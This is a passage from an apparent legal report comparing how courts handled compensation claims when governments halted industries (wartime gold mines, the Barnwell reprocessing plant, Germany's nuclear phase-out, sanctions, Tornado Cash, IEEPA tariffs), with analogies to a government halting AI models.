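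The plaintiff's case also depends on what the order forbids. An order against publishing weights raises the whole question of whether they are speech. A ban on papers or training code would be much easier to attack, and the State Department's retreat over Bernstein's paper suggests that officials know this. If a developer keeps its weights on its own servers and sells access, as with the two models that the June 2026 order took offline, nobody receives the weights, and a free-speech claim has to rest on the prompts and replies. Fletcher's remark about spoken commands supports protecting prompts, since a prompt is a person's own words even though it also operates a machine. Protection for the replies is less certain, because in 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's death, declined at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

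The gun case may be the most discouraging precedent for open weights. A developer who wants to release a model needs a ruling within weeks. The government can answer that nobody can recall a file once it is online. The Texas court kept a restriction in place because of that argument, without deciding whether the restriction was constitutional.

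## Industries ordered to stop: gold mines, nuclear reprocessing and German nuclear power

The encryption plaintiffs wanted permission to publish, but owners who have invested millions in a mine or a power station usually want money. American gold miners and the builders of a nuclear fuel plant both sued the United States after it stopped their businesses, and both lost. German power companies had to close their reactors after the Fukushima accident in Japan, and the state paid them about €2.4 billion. No court in these disputes reopened a closed business, so the suits were ultimately about who should bear the loss.

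### Gold mines in wartime

By 1942 the United States was short of copper for the war, and its copper mines were losing men to the army and to better-paid industries. The only remaining reserve of skilled miners was in the gold mines. The War Production Board, which rationed industrial materials, had already cut the gold mines off from new machinery. On 8 October 1942 it issued Limitation Order L-208, which gave most gold mines seven days to stop breaking new ore and sixty days to stop everything except maintenance. The board exempted small mines. It lifted the order on 30 June 1945, nearly 33 months later.

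Officials hoped that the gold miners would move to the copper mines, but they had no power to transfer civilians, and few miners went. The owners lobbied Congress during the war, and none sued until 1950. In 1952, when the time limit had run out on many claims, Congress gave the owners another year to file. The Court of Claims held in 1956 that the government had taken the right to mine from six companies and had to pay for it. It rejected the claims of three others, which could not show that they would have kept going without the order. Government lawyers estimated that the total bill could reach $60 million.

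The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). Justice Harold Burton distinguished the gold mines from the coal mines that officials had seized, because the government had never occupied the gold mines and had no use for them or their gold. It only wanted them to stop using up equipment and men. The owners also called the order arbitrary, but Burton thought officials had made a reasoned decision, even though disappointingly few miners moved. He noted that the ordinary remedy for an arbitrary order is an injunction, which the owners had not requested.

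Justice John Harlan dissented. L-208 was the only order of the war that openly shut down a lawful and productive industry, and in his view the government had got all it wanted, which was for the mines to stand idle. If it had seized the mines and left them idle, it would certainly have had to pay. Harlan thought it absurd for compensation to depend on the "ceremonial step of planting the American flag" at the mine.

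Harlan seems to have been right about the economics, since an owner loses the same income whether the government seizes a business or stops it. Burton's better argument was that the country was at war. Rationing touched nearly every business, and he thought temporary economic restrictions were insignificant beside the lives people were losing without compensation. That reasoning applies poorly to a peacetime order that stops a single AI company while every other business operates as usual. Government lawyers have nonetheless continued to cite the case for the simpler point that stopping a business is different from seizing it, including thirty years later against the owners of a plant in South Carolina.

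### The plant that never opened

Reprocessing separates the uranium and plutonium in spent nuclear fuel from the waste so that they can go into new fuel, but plutonium can also go into bombs. From the late 1950s the American government encouraged private companies to reprocess spent fuel. Allied-General Nuclear Services began building a reprocessing plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, in 1971.

The company had a construction permit, but the law also required a licence to operate, which the federal nuclear regulator had to refuse if granting it would be "inimical to the common defense and security". In 1971 a court ruling obliged the regulator to examine environmental effects more closely, and the company asked to keep building in the meantime. The regulator agreed, on condition that the company built at its own risk.

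In 1974 India tested an atomic device with plutonium from a reprocessing plant. French and West German firms were soon negotiating to sell the technology to Brazil and Pakistan. In April 1977 President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely, hoping this would help persuade other countries to give it up. In December, with the Barnwell plant nearly complete, the regulator ended most of the licensing proceedings.

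The company first tried to get that decision cancelled. In 1979 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and its neighbours, upheld the halt as a pause for study, but warned that the regulator could not put off deciding on the applications for ever. The applicants could return to court if the pause became unreasonably long, but they never challenged its length. After President Reagan lifted the ban in October 1981, Allied-General sued for $500 million instead of asking the regulator to resume its review.

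In *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States*, the U.S. Claims Court dismissed the suit. Judge Yannello considered it premature because the regulator had never refused a licence. A halt without a decision can last for years and still give the owner no final refusal to sue over. The judge also held that the company would have lost anyway, and the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for takings cases, agreed on that point in February 1988. The Federal Circuit's reasoning appears in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Allied-General Nuclear Services, et al., Petitioners v. United States of America* (1988), a brief urging the Supreme Court to leave the ruling in place.

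One of the court's two grounds was that Allied-General owned the plant but had never had the right to run it. The company argued that nobody in 1970 could have foreseen a refusal based on the spread of nuclear weapons abroad. The judges answered that a licensing power exists partly to deal with things nobody foresaw, especially given "the novelty of nuclear fission, the fearsome effect of its use in war". Yannello had reasoned that if the regulator's reason fell outside the statute, the halt was unlawful and the company should have had it cancelled elsewhere, and that if the reason fell within the statute, the company had been on notice of it from the start. The government's earlier encouragement didn't help the company either, because the judges regarded it as "jawboning" and found no contract or promise of a licence.

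The judges' other ground was the rule that nobody has a protected right to use property in a way that injures public safety, under which the Kansas brewery had lost in 1887. They applied it quite broadly. Barnwell might have leaked, or thieves might have stolen its plutonium, but Carter's main worry was that other countries would not stop reprocessing while Americans were doing it. Yannello had accepted, for the purposes of his ruling, that the government gave up domestic reprocessing as a "bargaining chip" in negotiations. A government that halted AI development at home to reach an agreement with other countries could make good use of this precedent.

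Later Supreme Court decisions have slightly weakened both grounds. The ruling for David Lucas weakened the danger defence, at least for land, and in 2001 the Court held that an owner who acquires property after a restriction is in place does not automatically lose a compensation claim. But Barnwell's owners had built a plant that was illegal to operate without a licence they did not yet have, and the reasoning based on that fact still looks solid. An AI developer who trained a model when no licence was required would have a better argument. Legislators worried about compensation therefore have some reason to introduce licensing before companies invest, although licensing raises the same free-speech problems as the encryption cases.

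NL Industries, a supplier, had built a costly fleet to carry spent fuel to Barnwell and was left with nothing to carry. In *NL Industries, Inc. v. United States* (1988), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit also rejected its takings claim, on the same day as Allied-General's, following the 1923 ruling about the buyer of steel plate. The court left the company free to argue that the government had broken an implied contract.

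### Germany after Fukushima: the three-month moratorium

Germany had already decided to give up nuclear power. A 2002 law gave each reactor a fixed allowance of electricity it could still produce and required it to close when the allowance ran out. Companies could transfer allowances from older reactors to newer ones, and the law set no final date. In late 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government delayed the phase-out by granting extra allowances, enough to keep the reactors running for another twelve years on average.

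A tsunami on 11 March 2011 caused three reactor cores at Fukushima to melt down. Three days after the tsunami, Merkel announced a three-month moratorium on the extension of reactor lifetimes. On 16 March the federal environment ministry told the German states, which supervise reactors on its behalf, to take the seven oldest plants off the grid for those three months. An eighth, Krümmel, was already out of service. The ministry relied on a clause that lets officials temporarily stop a plant that may be dangerous, although nothing about the German plants had changed.

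The state of Hesse ordered the energy company RWE to stop its reactor Biblis A and not to restart Biblis B, which was down for maintenance. RWE sued on 1 April. Under German law such a suit normally suspends the order, so RWE could in principle have restarted Biblis A, but it chose not to. E.ON and EnBW, which had received similar orders for two reactors each, complied and did not sue.

Parliament soon replaced the moratorium with legislation. A law of 31 July 2011 cancelled the extra allowances of 2010, permanently closed the eight reactors and set closing dates for the other nine, the last at the end of 2022. After that, the legality of the March orders mattered only for compensation claims.

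In February 2013 the higher administrative court in Kassel ruled that the Biblis orders were unlawful. Hesse had not given RWE a hearing, shown the kind of danger the clause required, or properly considered milder measures. The Federal Administrative Court refused to let Hesse appeal further. RWE then claimed €235 million in damages for the lost three months. E.ON asked for about €380 million and EnBW for €261 million over their own reactors.

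E.ON and EnBW lost their damages suits in 2016. German law denies damages for official wrongdoing to anyone who carelessly failed to use a legal remedy that would have prevented the loss. The courts in Hanover and Bonn held that the two companies should have challenged the orders at once, which would have let them keep their reactors running. RWE had done so and was in a stronger position, but it gave up its suit when the power companies settled with the government over the cost of storing nuclear waste. Germany therefore paid no damages for the unlawful part of its response to Fukushima. EnBW and E.ON had gone along with orders that were popular and came from officials they would have to deal with for years. An AI company might well do the same, and in Germany it would lose its claim for damages.

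### The Constitutional Court and the promised electricity

Subsidiaries of E.ON, RWE and the Swedish company Vattenfall challenged the law of July 2011 in the Federal Constitutional Court. The court could not award damages, but if it had found that the law expropriated the companies, they could have sued in the civil courts. German Economy Online (2016) reported that E.ON put its loss at €8 billion and that a total of €19 billion was at stake. EnBW could not bring a complaint because it belonged mostly to public bodies in Germany, which cannot invoke constitutional rights against the state. Vattenfall belongs to the Swedish state, but the judges made an exception for it, partly because it would otherwise have had no remedy against the law.

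On 6 December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court, in *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), upheld most of the law. The court settled an old German debate by holding that expropriation requires the state, or someone it favours, to acquire the property. Nobody had acquired the reactors or the allowances, so there was no expropriation and no automatic right to compensation. The American gold mines were in a similar position. But the law still had to strike a fair balance between the owners and the public, and it failed to do so in two respects.

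The claim over the 2002 allowances was the more expensive one. Parliament had granted the allowances to compensate the companies for ending their unlimited right to run their reactors, so the owners had special reason to rely on them. RWE had received the allowance for its reactor at Mülheim-Kärlich in return for dropping a damages suit against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate. Once Parliament fixed the closing dates, RWE and Vattenfall could no longer use up their allowances in their own plants, while their competitors could. The judges thought Parliament could have avoided this by staggering the dates differently, without moving the final one.

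The other problem was the money the companies spent between the vote for the extension in October 2010 and the moratorium in March 2011. Parliament had encouraged them to invest in their reactors, and they did not have to expect it to reverse the decision within the same term. They were due some settlement for what they had spent.

The judges gave much less protection to the extra allowances of 2010, although these were worth far more electricity. They were a political grant only a few months old, and the companies had given nothing in return, so Parliament could take them back without paying compensation. The judges also accepted that Parliament could react to Fukushima even though the accident had revealed no new danger in German reactors. They reasoned that, with a high-risk technology, it may matter that an event has changed how the public sees the risk. This lenient standard would help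 a European government that restricted AI after an accident in another country.

The closing dates stayed in force, and Parliament had until 30 June 2018 to repair the law. RWE conceded that the ruling would not affect the nuclear exit, according to Clean Energy Wire (2016), a news service on German energy policy. Parliament passed an amendment in July 2018, but Vattenfall filed a new complaint, and the Federal Constitutional Court found in *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) that the amendment had never come into force. It was to take effect once the European Commission had cleared it, and the Commission had sent only a non-binding letter. The judges added that the amendment would not have fixed the problem anyway, so the government had to start again nearly four years after losing on this point.

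### Vattenfall's treaty claim

Unlike RWE and E.ON, Vattenfall was a foreign investor, so it could also use the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments in its member countries. In May 2012 it claimed about €4.7 billion plus interest from Germany at the World Bank's arbitration centre in Washington. It pursued this claim at the same time as its constitutional complaint, which a company with an American takings claim could not have done.

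Germany had a good argument for dismissing the case. In March 2018 the EU's highest court held, in a dispute between a Dutch insurer and Slovakia, that EU law did not allow arbitration under an investment treaty between two member states. Germany told the tribunal that this also ruled out arbitration of a Swedish company's claim against Germany. The tribunal rejected the argument in August 2018 and continued with the case, but it never decided whether Germany had broken the treaty.

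### The settlement of 2021

In March 2021 the government and the four companies agreed on a payment that ended all of these proceedings. The contract is public (Deutscher Bundestag, *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs*, 2021). The sums below for the 2011 law are estimates by the companies or analysts, except for Vattenfall's, which is the amount it claimed from the tribunal.

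| Company | Claimed for the moratorium | Loss claimed or estimated from the 2011 law | Paid under the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | Nothing | €4.7 billion plus interest | €1,425 million |
| RWE | €235 million | About €6 billion | €880 million |
| EnBW | €261 million | No constitutional complaint | €80 million |
| E.ON | About €380 million | About €8 billion | €42.5 million |

The payments follow the 2016 ruling closely. The German Environment Ministry's *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*, a two-page summary of the talks, attributes €2,285 million of the total to electricity that RWE and Vattenfall could no longer produce, and €142.5 million to wasted investments. E.ON got so little because the judges had found that it could use up its 2002 allowances in its own plants. Most of the €19 billion in dispute was for the extra allowances of 2010 or the profits the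 companies had hoped to make on them, and the state paid nothing for those.

In return the companies dropped their cases and promised not to bring new ones over the phase-out. A company that went back to arbitration would have to repay the money with interest. Each side paid its own lawyers. The contract records that the parties still disagreed about whether EU law allowed Vattenfall's treaty claim.

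### Why the German state paid

Germany's judges gave the legislature especially broad leeway over nuclear plants because of how the plants affect the rest of society, and they didn't consider the companies' property more worthy of protection than American judges considered Barnwell's. The main difference was that the German state had made specific promises. It had allotted each reactor an amount of electricity by statute, as compensation for an earlier loss, and then made part of that allotment unusable. The American regulator had promised Allied-General only that it would consider an application, and the gold miners had been promised nothing.

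American law also makes the government pay when it breaks a definite commitment. Washington signed contracts with power companies in the 1980s to start collecting their spent fuel by 1998, but failed to do so. It has since paid them more than $10 billion, far more than Germany paid for the phase-out, although the same industry got nothing for Barnwell. The Claims Court recognised the distinction when it dismissed Allied-General's case, contrasting the company with the chemical firm Monsanto, which had a possible takings claim over trade secrets it gave to officials while a statute guaranteed their confidentiality.

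Three of the companies received a total of €142.5 million for relying on the 2010 extension, less than they had hoped, because the policy had lasted only a few months. German property law mattered more than this reliance, because it let the judges require partial compensation. American judges mostly cannot do that, so they have a strong reason to award nothing when full compensation would be very large.

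The effect of the treaty claim is harder to judge. RWE had no treaty claim, yet it received the same price as Vattenfall, €33.22 for each megawatt-hour it could no longer produce. The claim therefore doesn't seem to have earned Vattenfall a premium, though it may have raised the price for both. E.ON had refused to pay more than €13.92 per megawatt-hour for some of Vattenfall's spare allowances, and the government agreed to make up the difference to €33.22. The contract attributes the higher figure to market conditions, and electricity prices can explain at least part of it. But ending a case that could have cost billions was surely worth something to the finance ministry, which also signed the contract.

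For AI, this makes the government's earlier dealings with a developer important. If a government approved a model for five years, or promised a company market access in exchange for costly safety work, and then halted the model after a few months, the company's position would be much like RWE's. A company that had released its model without seeking approval would lose just as much money, but it would have no government promise to support its claim.

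None of this kept a German reactor open. The ministries declared that the agreement "has no consequences for the nuclear phase-out" (Amelang, 2021, *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros*), and the contract kept 31 December 2022 as the final date. The last three reactors closed fifteen weeks late, on 15 April 2023, because Russia had cut off gas supplies to Germany, which wanted every power station it had for the winter.

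## Sanctions: frozen assets, blacklists and the suits they provoked

The German power companies recovered some of their losses because the state had made them specific promises. The targets of economic sanctions have no such promises, and the government intends them to lose money. American courts have rejected their compensation claims for more than forty years, although some challengers have defeated sanctions by challenging the government's authority or procedure. European courts cancel sanctions more readily, and they awarded one Iranian company €50,000 in compensation.

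### The emergency powers Act

Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then regulate, block or prohibit almost any dealing in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The first such emergency, over Iran in 1979, was still in force more than forty years later.

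The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control runs most sanctions programmes and keeps a public list of people and companies that Americans may not deal with. A listed company still owns its American assets, but it cannot sell or spend them without a licence from the office. The ban also covers any firm at least half owned by listed parties. Americans who deliberately break it risk up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Foreign banks usually drop listed customers too, because they could otherwise lose access to dollars. The Treasury listed the Russian aluminium producer Rusal in April 2018, and the company's shares lost half their value on the next trading day. The Treasury took Rusal off the list nine months later, after its main owner, Oleg Deripaska, had given up control.

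Listings normally come without warning, since an owner who knew in advance would move the money. Officials may rely on classified files, and they hear the target's objections afterwards. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models came under export control law instead, but a President could probably use this Act to stop Americans from using a foreign developer's model.

### Claims against Iran

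Dames & Moore, an American engineering company, had studied sites for a planned nuclear power plant in Iran and said that the country's atomic energy organisation owed it $3,436,694.30. In November 1979, after Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage, President Carter froze the Iranian government's property in the United States. The Treasury allowed creditors to sue and to obtain attachments, court orders that hold a debtor's property until a case ends, but under its rules it could withdraw this permission at any time. Dames & Moore attached the property of several Iranian banks, and a court later awarded it the full amount.

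By then the hostages had been freed under the Algiers Accords of January 1981, which required the United States to cancel the attachments, end American lawsuits against Iran and hand over the assets. Creditors could take their claims to a new tribunal, with $1 billion of Iranian money set aside to pay its awards. Dames & Moore sued to keep its attachments. The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) quickly, because Iran could have claimed a breach if the assets had not been transferred by 19 July.

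The company lost. Justice Rehnquist held that the Act let the President cancel the attachments and transfer the assets. The Act did not expressly let him suspend the lawsuits, but Congress had accepted such settlements for so long that the Court treated its silence as consent. Rehnquist also rejected Dames & Moore's claim to compensation for the attachments, because the Treasury could revoke them and the company had therefore never acquired property in them. He left open whether suspending the lawsuit was a taking, and said the company could bring that claim in the Court of Claims. Justice Powell would also have left open whether cancelling the attachments was a taking. He wrote that the government must pay when it uses the lawful claims of a few people as "bargaining chips" in foreign policy.

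Thirteen of the former hostages and two of their wives tested Powell's idea. The Algiers Accords barred them from suing Iran over their 14 months in captivity, so they sued the US government for whatever they could have won from Iran. In *Belk v. United States* (1988), the Federal Circuit assumed that a right to sue is property but found no taking, because the President had made the agreement mainly for the hostages' benefit. The trial judge had remarked that none of them would have hesitated for "a millionth of a second" to choose freedom over a lawsuit. The appeals court also declined to consider whether the President could have got better terms, because it regarded that as a political question, which the Constitution leaves to the elected branches.

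The judges suggested that the hostages seek compensation from the other branches of government. The Congressional Research Service's *The Iran Hostages* recounts that they turned to Congress. In 2015, more than thirty years after their release, Congress set up a fund to pay each of them up to $4.4 million.

People with small business claims against Iran had a stronger case than the hostages, because no one could argue that the deal had freed them. By August 1989 the tribunal had decided 82 of their claims and had more than 2,200 left. In 1990 Washington settled all of them, along with a claim of its own, for $105 million. It kept $55 million and set aside $50 million for the claimants, which covered the full principal of the valid claims but only about a third of the interest. In *Abrahim-Youri v. United States* (1997), the Federal Circuit agreed that the government had extinguished the claims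 outright, which is closer to a seizure than to a regulation, but it awarded nothing. It reasoned that anyone who trades across borders knows that governments sometimes settle disputes without their citizens' consent, and that this risk is part of owning such property.

### Lost jobs and expired options

In January 1986 President Reagan, who accused Libya of supporting terrorism, banned Americans from working on projects there from 1 February. Six petroleum engineers had contracts with a Libyan oil company and expected to stay until they retired. They risked ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine if they stayed, so they came home and asked the US government for the value of their contracts.

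In *Chang v. United States* (1988), the Federal Circuit weighed the three Penn Central factors and found that all of them went against the engineers. The government had not taken over their contracts or their services, and they could work anywhere else, though probably for less. They had not invested in anything comparable to land, and in 1985 everyone in their business knew how bad relations with Libya were. They had no unpaid wages to claim, and the court considered pay for future work too speculative to count as a loss.

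Chris Paradissiotis, a Cypriot who worked for the American energy group Coastal, held options to buy 2,250 Coastal shares at $20.91 each, which were closer to ordinary property. Coastal put him on the boards of companies that ran a German oil refinery for the Libyan government, and in 1991 the Treasury listed him as an agent of Libya. The Treasury refused his repeated applications for a licence to sell or exercise the options, which expired in March 1997.

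Paradissiotis accepted that the freeze was lawful and argued only that the Treasury should have let him exercise the options and then frozen the proceeds. This was a modest request, since letting the options expire gave Washington nothing to bargain with. Judge Bryson rejected it in the Federal Circuit's *Paradissiotis v. United States* (2002). He wrote that sanctions are supposed to keep their targets from making profits, including profits they could collect only years later, and would hardly work if the targets could "stand in line to be compensated". He also measured Paradissiotis's expectations from 1990, when Paradissiotis was serving on the Libyan-controlled board and the sanctions had been in force for four years, rather than from 1985, when he received the options.

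American citizens who own foreign assets do no better. James Tindall held shares in Sberbank, a Russian state-controlled bank. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, his broker gave him until 25 May to sell them to a non-American, and he refused. He wrote to President Biden, offering the government the shares for $25 each or a weekly rent of $1 a share, and treated the lack of a reply as acceptance. He sued without a lawyer and lost in 2023, partly because the freeze served national security. In *Tindall v. United States* (2026), the Federal Circuit dismissed a second suit as a repeat of the first.

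The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Responses to International Conflict and Terrorism* found that courts had "universally" rejected takings claims over frozen foreign assets. Some judges had warned that a very long freeze might be different, but they have set no limit. A 2001 note from the same service mentions a Cuban case in which an 18-year freeze was not too long.

An American AI developer that sells to Americans could distinguish its claim from most of these cases, because the judges relied heavily on the idea that people who do business abroad accept the risk of disputes between governments. They often quote an 1870 Supreme Court passage about the losses that "a new tariff, an embargo, a draft, or a war" may bring. A company whose own government halts a domestic product has not taken that risk. The cases would be much stronger precedent against a developer that loses its foreign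 customers, or against an investor in a Chinese AI company.

### Wind farms near a navy training range

Plaintiffs who attack the government's procedure have done better. In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese executives of the machinery maker Sany, bought four small wind-farm companies in Oregon with sites in or near airspace that the US Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, learned of the deal only afterwards. CFIUS ordered Ralls to stop work, and in September 2012 President Obama ordered it to sell the wind-farm companies, but neither showed Ralls the evidence behind the orders.

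The President acted under the Defense Production Act, which bars courts from reviewing his findings about a foreign purchase. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, accepted that it could not question his decision but held that it could examine how he had reached it. Because Ralls owned the companies outright under Oregon law, due process required the government to give it notice, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond before the President decided. The court had already required much the same for groups on the State Department's list of terrorist organisations.

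The judges also rejected the argument that Ralls had given up its rights by buying without prior approval. Ralls did not need approval before it bought, so the judges treated its ownership as complete. Allied-General, the owner of the Barnwell plant, had lost its compensation claim partly because it needed a licence that it never had. A company that releases an AI model where no licence is required could make Ralls's argument when it asks for a hearing.

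In November 2014 the committee gave Ralls 3,487 pages of unclassified documents, according to vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*. Ralls still had to sell the wind farms under a 2015 settlement, but fDi Intelligence reported that the company could choose the buyer. Chinese state television identified the buyer as an Atlanta doctor of Chinese origin.

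The government settled even though it would probably have won in the end. The law firm Steptoe's *Ralls and US Government Settle Only CFIUS Suit in History* suggests that it wanted to protect the committee's power to issue orders without the President. Many lawyers doubted that this power existed, and a judge might have agreed. The power mattered even when unused, because a company that expects an order has little leverage in negotiating conditions. In 2018 Congress wrote into the statute a power for the committee to suspend deals under review.

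A procedural victory can achieve even less than the one Ralls won. The Ninth Circuit held in 2011 that the Treasury had violated the rights of Al Haramain, an Oregon charity that it accused of supporting terrorists, by giving too little notice of why it had frozen the charity's assets. The charity stayed on the list because the judges thought that better notice would not have changed the result.

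### Software that nobody can switch off

A ruling on an agency's authority can remove a restriction altogether, as it did for Tornado Cash. Transfers of the cryptocurrency ether are public, so anyone can trace coins between addresses. Tornado Cash lets users pay coins into a common pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address, which hides the link between deposit and withdrawal. The pools are smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that run automatically when they receive a request. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up their ability to change or stop the main pools.

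In August 2022 the Treasury listed Tornado Cash. It said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. According to Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024), the listing barred Americans from dealing with the service and covered its website and some wallet addresses. Six users sued, arguing that the Act lets the President block property and that a program nobody controls is not property.

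A judge in Texas deferred to the Treasury's broad definition of property and ruled against them in 2023. The following year the Supreme Court ended the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* describes how the appeals court for Texas then interpreted "property" for itself and decided that it must be something a person can own. The court ruled on 26 November 2024 that the unchangeable contracts did not qualify, according to *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* by Levin, McDonald and colleagues. An owner can keep other people out, but nobody could keep anyone out of these programs, and even the listing had not stopped the North Koreans from using them.

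The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the list on 21 March 2025. It presented this as a matter of discretion, cited the "novel legal and policy issues" involved, and told the Texas judge that the case was moot. He disagreed because the Treasury could list the service again. In April he ruled the listing unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it. The users had been unable to use the service lawfully for 31 months and received no compensation. Criminal law still applied, and in August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

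In *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, the law firm BCLP thinks that the ruling will not protect services whose operators keep some control. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse any customer, so the ruling would not help it. A model whose weights thousands of people have already downloaded is a closer match to Tornado Cash, but each copy sits on a computer that somebody owns, and a foreign developer usually keeps some rights in its work. The Treasury could also blacklist the developer, although that would not remove the copies.

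### The tariffs and their refunds

The government's costliest defeat came over tariffs, which no President before Donald Trump had imposed under the Act. In 2025 he used it to impose two sets. One covered goods from Canada, Mexico and China, and the other, which he called "reciprocal", covered goods from almost every trading partner. Importers sued, including the educational toy company Learning Resources.

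On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the Act does not authorise tariffs, which invalidated both sets (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs*, 2026). The Act lets the President "regulate" imports, but Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress and that a power to regulate does not necessarily include it (Paul, Weiss, *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*). Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine.

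Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting, thought it odd that a President could still ban all of a country's goods under the Act but not charge a small duty on them. Under the Act, a President could likewise forbid Americans to use a foreign AI model but could not charge a fee for admitting it. A ruling meant to limit the President's power may therefore lead him to choose a ban, the harsher measure.

The importers did not need to prove a taking to get their money back, because the government had collected it without authority. The total was $166 billion, according to a customs filing reported by ANI's *US Refunds $100B in Voided Trump Tariffs* (2026). By 31 July, customs officials had processed refunds worth $128.68 billion through a new system, including some not yet paid. BNN Bloomberg's *Trump administration refunds roughly US$100 billion in tariffs* (2026) reports that they had paid out about $100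 billion by early August.

The rest has been slower. Customs postponed the next phase of the refund system, saying it had to make sure that other duties were not affected, according to Law360's *Next Phase Of IEEPA Refund System 'Temporarily Delayed'*. On 12 November, Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds*, described a motion by lawyers for a class of importers that would make refunds automatic for every eligible company. Some of the money is going to consumers, according to CBS News' *How consumers can get a refund for Trump tariffs*.

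The $100 billion in tariffs already refunded to importers is about 35 times what Germany paid its power companies, but an AI developer could not expect anything similar. The refunds return money that importers paid into the Treasury and do not cover sales they lost because of the tariffs. A government that halts a product collects no money, so it has nothing to refund if a court later cancels the order.

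The government also imposed replacement tariffs within hours of the ruling, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. These rest on Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which limits them to 15 percent and, unless Congress extends them, to 150 days.

### Kadi and the demand for evidence

European judges also require a fair procedure, and they then check whether the evidence supports the listing. In October 2001, weeks after the 11 September attacks, a committee of the UN Security Council listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of Osama bin Laden. UN members had to freeze his assets, and the EU did so by regulation. Nobody showed him any evidence. He sued that December, and in 2005 the EU's lower court held that it had almost no power to review a measure the Security Council had required.

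The European Court of Justice disagreed in September 2008. It held that EU measures must respect fundamental rights even when they carry out a UN decision. The EU had violated Kadi's rights to be heard, to have a court review the measure, and to property. The judges annulled the freeze as it applied to him, but kept it in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct its mistakes.

The European Commission obtained a short summary of reasons from the UN, sent it to Kadi, considered his reply and listed him again before the three months were over. He sued again. The lower court ruled for him in 2010, and the Court of Justice confirmed the result in July 2013. It held that at least one of the stated reasons must be specific enough and rest on facts that the authorities can substantiate before a judge. By then the UN had taken him off its list, after 11 years.

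Kadi also challenged his American listing, and in 2012 a federal judge in Washington ruled against him. American courts ask only whether the Treasury had a reasonable basis for its decision, and they may read classified evidence that the plaintiff never sees. The Treasury took him off the list in 2014. Deripaska's challenge to his own listing failed in Washington in 2022 under the same test.

### Money for wrongful listings in Europe

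In October 2009 the British Treasury ordered the whole financial sector to stop doing business with Bank Mellat, one of Iran's largest banks, alleging that it had served companies involved in Iran's nuclear programme. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), a majority of the UK Supreme Court cancelled the order. Lord Sumption held that the Treasury should have let the bank respond before making the order, since there was no practical reason not to. He also found it irrational to single out one bank, because the nuclear suppliers that concerned the Treasury could still use the international banking system through other Iranian banks. An order that halts one AI model while comparable models stay on sale would face the same objection in a British court.

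The bank then sued for damages, which early press reports put at about $4 billion. It could sue because the Human Rights Act 1998 lets British judges award money for a violation of property rights, even if the state has acquired nothing. The Treasury settled in June 2019, just before the trial, and the two sides kept the amount confidential.

The EU's only well-known award was far smaller. In May 2011 the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, listed an Iranian company, Safa Nicu Sepahan, as a supplier to the uranium enrichment plant at Fordow. The company denied this, and the Council never produced any evidence. In November 2014 the General Court annulled the listing and awarded the company €50,000 for the harm to its reputation.

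Most claimants fail the EU's test of a sufficiently serious breach because EU institutions usually have wide discretion. In this case the judges found that the Council had no discretion, since it may not list anyone without evidence. The company also sought about €7.7 million for lost contracts and other business losses, but got none of it because it could not prove that the listing had caused them. The Court of Justice upheld the whole judgment in 2017. Bank Refah Kargaran, another Iranian plaintiff, sought more than €100 million and got nothing. The Council had given inadequate reasons, but the judges held that this alone does not make the EU liable.

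Investment treaty claims may be the larger risk for European governments. In 2024 the Russian billionaire Mikhail Fridman brought a $16 billion claim against Luxembourg over his frozen assets there. The EU responded in July 2025 with rules that forbid its members to recognise or enforce arbitration awards over its Russia sanctions.

### What the regulators changed

The Kadi litigation changed how the UN and the EU list people. The Security Council began to publish summaries of its reasons, and in 2009 it created an ombudsperson to hear appeals from people on the al-Qaeda list. Most people whose cases the office has completed have come off the list. The EU Council now sends its reasons to the people it lists, gives them the evidence if they ask, and regularly reviews each listing. Its files are largely press articles and company records, because it can show these to the other side. Since 2015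 the General Court has had a procedure for considering secret evidence.

When the Council loses a case, it often lists the same party again with a better-supported case. It lost to the National Iranian Tanker Company in July 2014 and relisted it seven months later, this time for financially supporting the Iranian government. The courts upheld the new listing. In April 2024 Fridman and his business partner Petr Aven won a judgment against their 2022 listings, but both stayed on the list because the Council had renewed the measures with new reasons in the meantime.

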